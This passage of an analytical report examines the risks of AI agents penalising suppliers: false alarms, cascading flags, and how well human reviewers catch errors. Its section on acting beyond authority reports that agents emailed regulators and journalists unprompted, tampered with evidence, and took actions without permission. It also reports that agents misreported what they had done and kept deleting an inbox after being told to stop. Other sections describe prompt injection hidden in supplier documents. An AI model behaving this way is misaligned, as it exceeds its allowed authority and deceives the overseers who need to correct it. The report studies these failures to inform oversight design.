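Even with human involvement, 44 percent of findings were wrong. An employee who saw only the averaged wages would have had the same misleading evidence as the software. To clear the woman in the example, the employee would have needed her actual dates of work, perhaps from a call to her employer.

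The clothing retailer's agent could repeat both mistakes. It could average a factory's capacity over the year, and it could treat an unanswered question as an admission. The retailer should count silence against a supplier only if it has some evidence that the question reached someone who could answer it.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Subpostmasters run many British post offices as small businesses under contract to the Post Office. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office usually demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference.

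Enforcement involved people as well as software. Helpline staff took calls from operators who could not explain a shortfall. Auditors visited branches and counted the cash. Managers suspended operators and ended their contracts, investigators interviewed them, and lawyers decided whether to sue or prosecute. At each of these stages, somebody could have investigated whether Horizon had produced a false shortfall.

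Many of these people treated the figure from Horizon as proof that the money was missing. Psychologists have also studied this kind of deference to software. Extra checks by auditors did not help, because an auditor could count the cash correctly and compare it with an incorrect total on the screen. The careful count made the shortfall seem more certain, although it had not tested the software.

Operators could not easily prove that the total was wrong. When they closed an accounting period, Horizon let them accept a shortfall and pay it, but gave them no option to dispute it. They could phone the helpline, but they had only limited access to the transaction records that might have shown the cause.

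In 2019, the High Court decided two parts of *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by more than 500 claimants, most of them former operators. In the first, it held that the contract did not make operators automatically liable for every shortfall. They were responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, or by their assistants, and the Post Office had to prove that a loss was real. In the second, it found that defects in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the operator's knowledge.

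Lee Castleton, who ran a post office in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office suspended him in 2004 and sued him for about £25,000. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, nearly 13 times the sum it had sued for. He went bankrupt.

More than 900 people received criminal convictions in cases that relied on Horizon, and some went to prison. In 2024, Parliament passed a law to quash most of the remaining convictions at once. The public inquiry's first report, published in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of what happened. By then, compensation had exceeded £1 billion.

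Horizon has no official error rate comparable to Michigan's because nobody has rechecked every shortfall, and some of the shortfalls were real. The case shows that a false alarm can go uncorrected for years despite a series of human decisions if each person relies on the same data. Neither another signature on a supplier's suspension nor a second automated check adds much protection without new evidence.

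### What a wrongful penalty costs

Withheld payments and suspensions can be especially hard on small firms, and marketplaces impose both in large numbers. In the second half of 2023, Amazon suspended payments about 300,000 times in its EU store on its own initiative and suspended accounts about 700,000 times. Many of these actions may have stopped fraud, and some of the accounts may have belonged to non-sellers. The complaint figures count restored accounts and restored product pages together. A marketplace could have a low overall reversal rate and still wrongly freeze the income of many small businesses.

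A 2020 report by the antitrust subcommittee of the US House of Representatives cited an estimate that 37 percent of Amazon's outside sellers had no other source of income. If Amazon wrongly suspends one of these sellers, nearly all of the seller's new orders stop at once. A 56-day dispute in November and December can make a toy shop miss its most important season.

Individual claimants in Michigan faced a similar problem. The agency took money from people who had recently been out of work, and some declared bankruptcy. A refund years later could not make up for a lost home or a damaged credit record.

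Harm to a factory can also hurt its workers. This happened in Bangladesh at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when clothing brands cancelled orders. Mark Anner of Pennsylvania State University surveyed 316 factories there in March 2020. Nearly half reported that buyers had cancelled a lot or most of their finished or nearly finished orders, and 58 percent had shut down most or all of their operations. About 80 percent of the factories that had dismissed workers said they had done so without severance pay.

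These buyers were responding to a collapse in sales, not enforcing compliance rules, and many factories lost several customers at once. One retailer's suspension would usually do less damage, but the harm would spread in much the same way. The factory has already bought cloth and paid people to sew it, so it may run out of money before it finds another buyer. If the retailer must stop new orders while it investigates, paying for finished goods would reduce that risk, where the law allows it.

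Even a justified penalty can harm the people the rule is meant to protect. In 2006, Nike announced that it would stop ordering footballs from Saga Sports, a Pakistani manufacturer that employed several thousand people. Nike had found that Saga was sending balls out to be stitched in homes, where Nike could not properly check for child labour. People made this decision with evidence of a real breach, but the loss of orders still threatened the jobs of stitchers who had no say in where Saga sent its work.

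Nike resumed production in the same city the following year with another manufacturer, which agreed to employ its stitchers in registered workplaces. That may have improved conditions for the workers it hired, but it did not make up for the wages that former Saga workers lost in between, and those it did not hire did not benefit from the better rules.

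## What new failures do AI agents bring?

Michigan's software averaged every claimant's earnings the same way, so its false accusations followed a pattern that the agency could later look for. An AI agent built on a language model may make mistakes that follow no such pattern. It could suspend one supplier and clear an identical one the next day. It could also take a step that nobody authorised, or change its decision because of how a supplier worded a letter. Nearly all the evidence about these failures comes from simulations with language-model agents, none of which penalised a supplier, so the lessons for enforcement are inferences.

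### Different decisions in identical cases

The most detailed measurements come from the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a beer supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, they decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they cannot fill on time. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small rise in customer demand often causes large swings in the factory's orders, called the bullwhip effect.

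In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players in a 25-week supply chain game with language-model agents. They ran the game 30 times for each model, with the same customer demand and instructions each time. Agents with a consistent ordering policy would have produced similar costs in every run.

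| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

On average, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33 percent and Qwen-3 by 77 percent compared with teams of students who had played the same game. But in GPT-5 mini's worst run, costs were more than twice its average, even though the game had not changed.

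The differences between runs also grew within each game, an effect Long and colleagues call "agent bullwhip". For each player and week, they calculated the variance of the order over the 30 runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance is larger for a player further up the chain, or for the same player in a later week. With Qwen-3, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. An odd order in one week changes the stock and backlog in the next. The agents respond to those changes, and the runs drift further apart.

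Some of the variation in a real supply chain would come from customers. To separate this from the agents' own instability, the researchers split the variance of an order q into two parts, where D is the pattern of customer demand:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The variance in an agent's orders has two parts. The first is how much the average order changes from one demand pattern to another, and the second is how much orders differ when demand is the same. Suppose an agent orders either 8 or 12 cases when demand is steady and either 14 or 26 when it rises, and all four outcomes are equally likely. The average orders are 10 and 20, so the first part is 25. The variances around those averages are 4 and 36, so the second part is their average, 20. The agent itself causes 20 of the total variance of 45.

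When the researchers kept customer demand constant at four units a week, the first part disappeared. Orders still varied, and the variation again increased up the chain and over time.

A fixed rule always responds the same way to the same customer demand. In enforcement, the evidence takes the place of demand. If a clothing retailer gave its agent the same file on a supplier 30 times and got 21 suspensions and 9 clearances, the supplier's conduct could not explain the difference.

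A common remedy is to ask a model several times and use its most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for each order, and the orders still varied widely. They concluded that the models have no stable ordering policy. The models overreact to backlogs or overlook beer already on its way, and asking again often produces the same poor reasoning. Any remaining variation also affects orders in the following weeks.

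Voting might work better for penalties, because a single decision to suspend has less feedback than a weekly order. But voting makes an agent more consistent even when it is usually wrong. If an agent would wrongly suspend a certain supplier in 30 percent of independent attempts, a majority vote over 11 attempts would do so only about 8 percent of the time. If it would wrongly suspend the supplier in 70 percent of attempts, the vote would raise that to 92 percent.

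Two other remedies did help in the Beer Game. A budget cap limited an agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand. With Qwen-3, it reduced the variation from 26 to 12 percent of the average and the highest cost by 45 percent. Further training on simulated games, in which the model learned to favour decisions that led to lower costs, cut the variation to 13 percent and the average cost from 1,585 to 952.

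The retailer could copy the cap by limiting how many suppliers its agent may suspend in a day. This would prevent a mass suspension after one bad week of data, but it would not help the agent choose the right suppliers to suspend. A cap is also hard to set. Long and colleagues warn that a loose cap offers little protection and a tight one can stop an agent from responding to a real shock.

Training is harder to copy. It worked when one shared model learned from the results of all four players, but when the researchers trained a separate model for each player on that player's costs alone, the agents did worse than with no extra training. Similarly, an enforcement agent trained only on the retailer's losses would ignore the $280,000 that falls on the supplier in the earlier example of a wrongful suspension. Also, the cost of a bad order shows up within weeks in the Beer Game, while the retailer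 may never find out that a suspension was wrongful.

People are inconsistent too. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran another version of the game with DeepSeek and GPT models, 32 times for each set-up. The agents reproduced the ordinary bullwhip effect, with order variance rising by 74 to 82 percent, but the variance averaged only 39 for the basic DeepSeek agents, compared with 8,434 for people in an earlier experiment. The medians were about 19 and 20, so a few extreme games must account for most of the human average.

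These figures describe swings within a game, so they do not contradict the differences Long and colleagues found between identical games. The same study also tested a fixed rule that adjusts orders to recent demand, and the rule produced no significant bullwhip effect. An enforcement agent might likewise be steadier than a group of managers with different habits but less steady than a fixed rule.

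### How one wrong flag spreads

In the Beer Game, a supply chain simulation, each agent places an order that the next agent has to fill. Accusations could spread from company to company in a similar way, though the evidence for this is indirect.

Suppose the retailer's agent confuses Sunrise Apparel with an unrelated company, Sunrise Garments, and suspends Sunrise Apparel for undeclared subcontracting. The retailer reports its suspensions to a risk database that other clothing brands use. Agents at four of those brands read the entry and suspend Sunrise Apparel as well. If those brands also report their suspensions, the database will list five buyers that have suspended the same supplier.

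These five flags are no stronger evidence than one, because four are copies of the first. At the earlier catch rate of 90 percent and false alarm rate of 5 percent, each independent flag multiplies the odds of a breach by 18. If 2 percent of suppliers are in breach, one flag means a 27 percent probability of breach. Five independent flags would raise that to more than 99.99 percent, but the copies leave it at 27 percent. An agent can avoid counting copies as independent evidence only if the database records which buyers investigated for themselves.

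A correction may spread more slowly than the accusation. The retailer can lift its own suspension in a minute once it notices the mix-up, but the other four brands have to hear about the correction, believe it and update their own records.

The harm can also reach companies that nobody accused. Suppose the agent wrongly removes a dye house from the retailer's authorised list. Six clothing factories that use it for the retailer's shirts have to find another, and each delivers $100,000 worth of shirts two weeks late. If the contract sets a 5 percent fine for late delivery, the retailer's accounts system deducts $30,000 in total. The agent may then treat the delays, which its own mistake caused, as a sign that the six factories are overloaded and so more likely to be using undeclared subcontractors.

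Fixed rules could also cause much of this. Amazon's rules on handling times and punctuality already affect each other without any language model. Language models could make it worse by passing on suspicions as free text. One agent might write that a supplier's name is a "possible match" with a company linked to forced labour, and the next agent's summary might leave out "possible". The table separates the documented steps from the inferred ones.

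| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Brands check suppliers against shared risk databases | Documented in trade press reports on compliance software |
| One buyer's wrong flag leads other buyers to suspend the supplier | Reasoned |
| Unstable decisions grow as they pass from agent to agent | Documented for orders, in the simulated Beer Game |
| A factory that loses several customers at once dismisses workers | Documented in Bangladesh in 2020, where falling sales were the cause |
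| A suspension makes other companies deliver late and pay fines | Reasoned from common contract terms |

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a March 2026 workshop of 30 specialists in Valencia. They recommend that, before deployment, developers analyse how the failure or manipulation of one agent could cause failures in others that depend on it. They also warn that each further step in such a chain makes it harder to trace who was responsible, which would complicate any claim for compensation. The workshop collected expert opinions and did not measure how often such chains occur.

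### Acting beyond authority

A language-model agent may use one of its tools for a purpose nobody intended, whereas fixed software takes only the actions its programmers wrote into it. Some agents do this because they follow instructions badly. In the Beer Game, a supply-chain simulation, Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25 percent of cases.

Other agents can do their assigned task and then act beyond it. Radical Compliance's *Uh-Oh* describes a test of Anthropic's Claude 4, which nobody had programmed to report misconduct. In the test, it found fraudulent data and wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration about it, copying in the financial regulator and the news organisation ProPublica.

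*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers told agents to read, summarise and log internal company documents. Half of the 128 invented cases contained evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as distributing expired medicine, while the rest looked similar but described ordinary business. The agents also had tools that the task did not require, for sending emails and for exporting, altering or deleting files. The researchers tested 12 models, including four with much of their safety training removed, and ran each case five times per model.

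Across all models, agents contacted outsiders such as regulators or journalists in 13.0 percent of the runs with wrongdoing and 2.8 percent of the harmless ones. They tampered with evidence in 32.2 percent and 9.9 percent of these runs, respectively. GPT-5 mini took an unauthorised step in 0.3 percent of its runs, while four open models with their normal safety training did so in 43 to 48 percent.

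Safety training seems to explain part of this behaviour, since it teaches models to prevent harm to the public. When the researchers tested a version of Google's Gemma without much of that training, the rate of contact with outsiders in the wrongdoing cases fell from 43.4 to 6.9 percent. For Mistral, it fell from 27.5 to 0.3 percent. But it hardly changed for Llama, and both Llama and Qwen took other unauthorised steps more often. Removing safety training is therefore not a reliable fix, and it would also allow other harms.

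One argument for letting agents report violations is that a warning to the authorities could save lives. If a factory has locked its fire exits, for example, the retailer might prefer to keep quiet. Keluskar and colleagues focus on whether a company can predict what its agent will do, and do not claim that the agent should always follow the company's instructions.

The argument for reporting weakens when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose the retailer's agent reads one file on each of the 2,000 suppliers, 40 of which are guilty. At the average rates in the test, it would report about 5 guilty suppliers and 55 innocent ones to outsiders, so about 11 out of 12 reports would be about innocent companies. Real files would rarely be as blatant as the invented ones, and a careful firm would not choose a model with average results. Still, a report to an authority is the hardest enforcement action to undo.

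Some models also misjudge what counts as wrongdoing. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a tool for auditing AI models in simulated situations. In its tests, models sometimes tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, even though the documents explicitly stated that these acts were harmless. Anthropic calls the models' decisions about disclosure "noisy and brittle" and suggests that the models respond partly to the structure of the story. An inspection report that mentions secretive managers and missing files might therefore prompt an accusation even if it describes no breach. The tested models had powerful tools and explicit instructions to act on their own, so the behaviour may be rarer in agents with narrower roles.

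Agents can also exceed their authority to finish a task. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that the model would go ahead without asking the user for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done.

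These two faults would be worse for the retailer together. Suppose a supplier ignores a request for documents, and the agent has instructions to close the case by Friday. An agent with the first fault might suspend the supplier to meet the deadline, if its login allows that. If it also had the second fault, it might then tell the manager that it had only sent a reminder. The purchasing system's own records would show the suspension, but the manager would have little reason to check them.

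OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding what the company calls "laziness", when a model gives up at an obstacle. An enforcement agent that stopped whenever it was unsure would exceed its authority less often but leave more cases for people to finish.

### Documents written by the accused

A supplier writes much of the evidence used to judge its compliance, including its declarations, invoices and replies to questions. It can deceive fixed software by entering a false number. A language model can also mistake evidence for instructions, because it receives both as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Text in a supplier's document can therefore influence the decision as if it were an instruction from the retailer. Researchers call this prompt injection, and Jenkins and colleagues list it among the emerging threats to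 AI agents.

A guilty supplier could use this weakness to escape a penalty, and a dishonest competitor could use it to get an innocent supplier penalised, much as some sellers already file abusive complaints against rivals on Amazon. Ordinary persuasion may also affect the agent's decisions. If the agent gives weight to fluent explanations, a large supplier with a legal department has an advantage over a small workshop that answers in broken English.

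This weakness is hard to separate from the agent's main advantage, its ability to act on text nobody planned for, such as the inspector's report about the flood. The retailer could have the model extract a few facts from each document and use software with fixed rules to decide the case. That would leave much less room for manipulation, but the decision would again leave out the flood. The retailer could also check important claims against sources the supplier does not control, such as weather records or its own inspector.

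The supermarket test in *Think Before You Act* included a manipulative input, but ten runs with one type of input are weak evidence of how well an agent would resist a supplier that keeps trying until something works.

An agent can also resist manipulation without reporting it. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) tests whether assistants tell their user when a document contains a hidden message. In one task, the assistant reviews an invoice, and the harmful version of the message tells it to approve the invoice. An assistant that ignores the message handles that invoice correctly. But if it says nothing, the company does not learn that somebody tried to influence the assistant, and may keep trusting the sender's other documents.

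The retailer would still have to investigate before penalising the supplier for a hidden message. Suppliers pass on certificates and shipping papers that other companies wrote, and may not know everything in them. A competitor could also plant such a message to frame a supplier.

### Are newer models more reliable?

Many of the models in these experiments were small or already outdated in 2026, so a firm might expect its own agent to do better. The average results support this. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs in the Beer Game by 70 percent. In the test by Keluskar and colleagues, GPT-4o mini took unauthorised steps in 7.7 percent of runs, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT-5 mini. Jiang, Hong and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning ordered more steadily, with median order variance falling from 23 to 14 for the GPT agents. A later study on Anthropic's research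 blog reports substantial progress on older tests in which models had used blackmail, but also harmful behaviour in other simulated workplaces.

Consistency improved less clearly. For the older models that Long and colleagues tested, costs varied by 13 to 46 percent of their averages, and GPT-5 mini's still varied by 45 percent. Because its average was so much lower, the variation in absolute terms was probably smaller. GPT-5 mini was also the model that almost never took an unauthorised step in the other experiment. A model can therefore stay within its role and still decide identical cases differently, so a firm has to test role compliance and consistency separately.

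Some newer models have been worse than older ones at staying within scope. OpenAI's Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in both honesty and scope. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 percent of simulated cybersecurity tests, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which faced fewer tests. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have recognised that the situation was not real. These percentages can't be applied to supplier enforcement, but they are evidence against assuming that each new model will respect its limits better than the last.

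One possible reason is that developers train models to complete long tasks without help. A model that is better at getting past obstacles may also be better at getting past a rule that requires it to wait for a manager.

OpenAI caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it, which shows that a developer's own tests can work. Those tests do not cover the retailer's contracts and suppliers, so the retailer would need to run its own test whenever it changes models. A short test could easily miss a rare failure. If a new model takes an unauthorised step in 0.3 percent of cases, the retailer should expect three or four such steps a year across 1,200 flagged orders. There is a 74 percent chance that none would occur in a test of 100 cases. The retailer would have to test about 1,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

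## Which decisions need a person, and do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Even a thousand test cases can miss some of an agent's failures, so the clothing retailer also needs people to check its agent's decisions about real suppliers. These checks are only useful if the reviewers can tell a wrongful penalty from a justified one. The evidence on whether people can do this comes from medicine, government, software development and simulated office work, so applying it to supplier penalties is an inference.

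### Five kinds of human check

| Form of oversight | Errors it can catch | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case approval | False alarms, mistaken identity, too severe an action | Before any harm | Every action waits for a person |
| Approval above an authority limit | The same errors, in cases above the limit | Before any harm | Only cases above the limit wait |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Obvious anomalies, such as a burst of suspensions | During the action or soon after | None, unless the person stops the agent |
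| Sampling afterwards | Recurring errors, including those nobody complained about | Days or weeks later | None |
| Appeal to a person | Errors that the affected party notices and can contest | After the harm has begun | None for the firm, but the penalty may stay in force meanwhile |

Case-by-case approval offers the best chance of preventing harm, but the reviewer sees only the cases the agent flags. If the agent clears a supplier that used an undeclared factory, nobody is asked to approve that decision. Sampling can find the mistake if the sample includes suppliers the agent cleared.

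An authority limit saves time, but several small actions can add up to a serious one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead it to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the tool and the recipient are both allowed. Similarly, if the retailer's agent may hold any single shipment without approval, it could effectively suspend a supplier by holding six of its shipments in a row. The limit should therefore cover the combined effect of the agent's recent actions against the same supplier.

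Live monitoring suits failures that people can recognise at a glance, such as 50 suspensions in an hour when the agent usually makes one a week. But on a dashboard, one wrongful suspension looks just like a justified one. The stop control must also work without the agent's cooperation, for example by cutting off its login to the purchasing system. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

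An appeal brings in evidence that only the supplier may have, but it comes after the decision. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that appeals put the burden of seeking a review on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask for one.

### Which cases should wait for approval?

The earlier test for acting without approval compared the cost of waiting with the whole loss from a wrongful penalty. But if the firm finds a mistake later, it can undo part of that loss. The case for approval therefore rests on the part it cannot undo. Approval before the action is worthwhile when

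(1 − p) × r × u × S > p × h × t + c

As in that test, p is the probability that the supplier is guilty, r is the share of false alarms the reviewer catches, h × t is the harm a guilty supplier causes during the wait, and c is the cost of the review. The uncertainty is 1 − p. S is the severity, or the total loss if the action is wrongful, and u is the share of that loss that a later correction cannot undo. The formula assumes that a reviewer who wrongly clears guilty suppliers would make the same mistake after the action as before it.

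The table applies this rule to the enforcement actions ranked earlier, using invented losses. It assumes the retailer's 27 percent probability that the supplier is guilty, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of false alarms, a $150 review and a one-day wait. If the supplier is guilty, the wait causes $480 of harm in most cases, $20,000 if a shipment is about to leave, and nothing if the action is a fine.

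| Enforcement action | Loss if wrongful | Share that cannot be undone | Loss prevented by approval | Cost of approval | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | $200 | 100% | $102 | $280 | Agent |
| Hold on plain T-shirts | $5,000 | 50% | $1,280 | $5,550 | Agent |
| Hold on winter coats in November | $60,000 | 90% | $27,600 | $5,550 | Person |
| Withheld payment to a small factory | $30,000 | 80% | $12,300 | $280 | Person |
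| Fine | $1,000 | 10% | $51 | $150 | Agent |
| Suspension | $300,000 | 60% | $92,000 | $280 | Person |
| Termination | $1,000,000 | 90% | $460,000 | $280 | Person |
| Report to an authority | $200,000 | 95% | $97,100 | $280 | Person |

The results in the last four rows would be the same even if the invented losses were off by half. The results for the holds are more sensitive to the figures. If a manager on call could answer within an hour, the cost of waiting for approval of the T-shirt hold would fall from $5,550 to about $375, so approval would be worthwhile.

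A refund undoes most of the loss from a mistaken fine, but only if somebody discovers the mistake, so a firm can't treat a penalty as reversible just because it can issue refunds. If the retailer never rechecks its fines and the supplier is afraid to complain, the whole $1,000 is lost. Human approval would then cost $150 and prevent an average loss of $511.

The rule determines who decides, but a person may need more evidence before deciding. Since 27 percent is too low for a suspension, the agent could immediately hold one shipment of T-shirts while the manager investigates.

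*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software for AI agents that already sorts actions in a similar way, by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The retailer could block terminations and reports to authorities, so that its agent could not even propose them with a ready-made button.

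The whole left side of the formula is multiplied by r, so if reviewers catch no false alarms (r = 0), requiring approval has no benefit for any action, however severe, and only adds cost and delay.

### What review does to 134 flags

The retailer's monitoring flagged 134 suppliers, of which 36 were guilty and 98 innocent. A proper review might take three hours, enough to read the shipping papers, check the factory's capacity and phone the supplier. Reviewing all 134 would take 402 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

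Suppose the reviewers confirm 90 percent of the true flags and 30 percent of the false ones. They would confirm the flags on about 32 guilty suppliers and 29 innocent ones. Their review would clear 69 innocent suppliers and raise the share of correct findings from 27 to 52 percent, which is still below the 75 percent needed for suspension. Suspending every supplier whose flag they confirmed would prevent about $3.2 million in harm but cause about $8.8 million in wrongful losses.

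For 75 percent of the findings to be right, reviewers who confirm 90 percent of the true flags could confirm no more than 11 percent of the false ones. Alternatively, a second person with the same error rates could independently review the 62 confirmed cases. About 29 guilty and 9 innocent suppliers would remain, so 77 percent of the findings would be right. This second review would take another 185 hours and let about three more guilty suppliers go. To stay independent, the second reviewer would have to work without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, and preferably with new evidence.

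### What experiments show about approval

The 30 percent is an assumption. Experiments with AI agents suggest that people who approve actions quickly do worse, and that their performance depends heavily on what they see on the screen.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent in email, document and procurement tasks. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the proposed actions broke the user's original instructions. The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four screens.

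| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

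With only a short description, reviewers approved more than half of the forbidden actions. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the screen that organised the information reduced wrongful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. On violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers did equally badly with both screens, with 7 wrongful approvals out of 30 on each. The reviewers were unpaid volunteers, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

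If the retailer's reviewers performed like these volunteers, 38 percent of their findings would be correct with a short description of each case, and 57 percent with the best screen. Reviewers who spend three hours on a case and make a phone call should decide better than volunteers who spend 33 seconds. But a manager who has to clear all 134 cases in one 40-hour week would have only 18 minutes for each.

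Asking people for approval less often does not necessarily help. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another had an AI model review the actions, and the third set rules in advance for which kinds of action the agent could take without asking, had to ask about or could never take.

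The group with standing rules saw fewer requests, about 11 instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, a person had approved 133, so sending cases to a person did not reliably prevent mistakes. Based on the published counts, about 60 percent of the overreach got past this group, compared with about 40 percent for people who approved each action and 46 percent for the AI reviewer. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show that fewer requests caused the worse decisions.

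Eighteen requests are also few compared with a real working day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often approval fails in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people who approve the same thing repeatedly may be tired or under pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals is poor evidence that they trust the agent. A retailer that gave its agent more freedom because managers had approved its last 200 suspensions could be mistaking fatigue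 for trust.

### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. It takes two forms. A person may follow wrong advice, or may overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. Most experiments test only the first form, the one that would lead a manager to confirm a wrongful suspension.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and made 38 correct judgements wrong. Those 38 give an automation bias rate of about 7 percent of all assessments, so the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change how often experts followed wrong advice, but it seemed to make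 the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched from their first answer to incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of cases in one sample and 3.9 percent in the other. Like the rates for the medical experts, these are much lower than the rates of wrongful approval in the experiments with agents. One likely reason is that the participants formed their own opinion first, whereas an approval request starts with the agent's conclusion.

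The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they viewed AI favourably. Suppose the retailer's manager can confirm a suspension with one click but must write a page to refuse it. The form would then push the manager towards suspension, even if nobody intended that.

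### Does human oversight make bad systems look safe?

Green reviewed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and often override it when it is right. Explanations can even increase their trust in incorrect advice. Green also sees a contradiction in the task. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes.

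The second flaw is that oversight can protect a bad system from criticism. If a person has the final say, an agency can credit the algorithm for successes and blame the person for failures. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose the system bore more responsibility than the officers who used it. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

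The retailer's example fits this argument. Its monitoring sends managers nearly three false flags for every true one. If a manager confirms a wrongful suspension, the retailer can say a person made the decision, although the people who set the false alarm rate at 5 percent did more to cause the suspension. Cutting that rate to about 0.6 percent would achieve more than the 402 hours of review.

Other evidence suggests that some reviewers do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from an online platform, who had little stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own work, and all four studies that found none were of this kind. A compliance manager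 who knows the suppliers might therefore do better than an online worker predicting whether a stranger will reoffend. However, the survey covers few studies, and an expert who has to meet a quota may behave more like an online worker.

Green acknowledges some counter-evidence. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scored reports of neglect. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues also suggests that better information can make oversight much more effective, though it did not fully solve the problem. Imperfect review may still be better than none. In Michigan, fraud findings with human involvement were wrong about half as often as automatic ones, though the two groups of cases may have differed.

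These points weaken Green's claim about ability more than his claim about responsibility, because even an excellent reviewer could make it easier for the retailer to keep bad monitoring software. Green does not propose to remove people. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that the planned oversight works in experiments. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He would accept mostly automated decisions when they need little discretion and the algorithm is well tested. He thinks an untrustworthy algorithm should have no role in decisions that need a lot of discretion.

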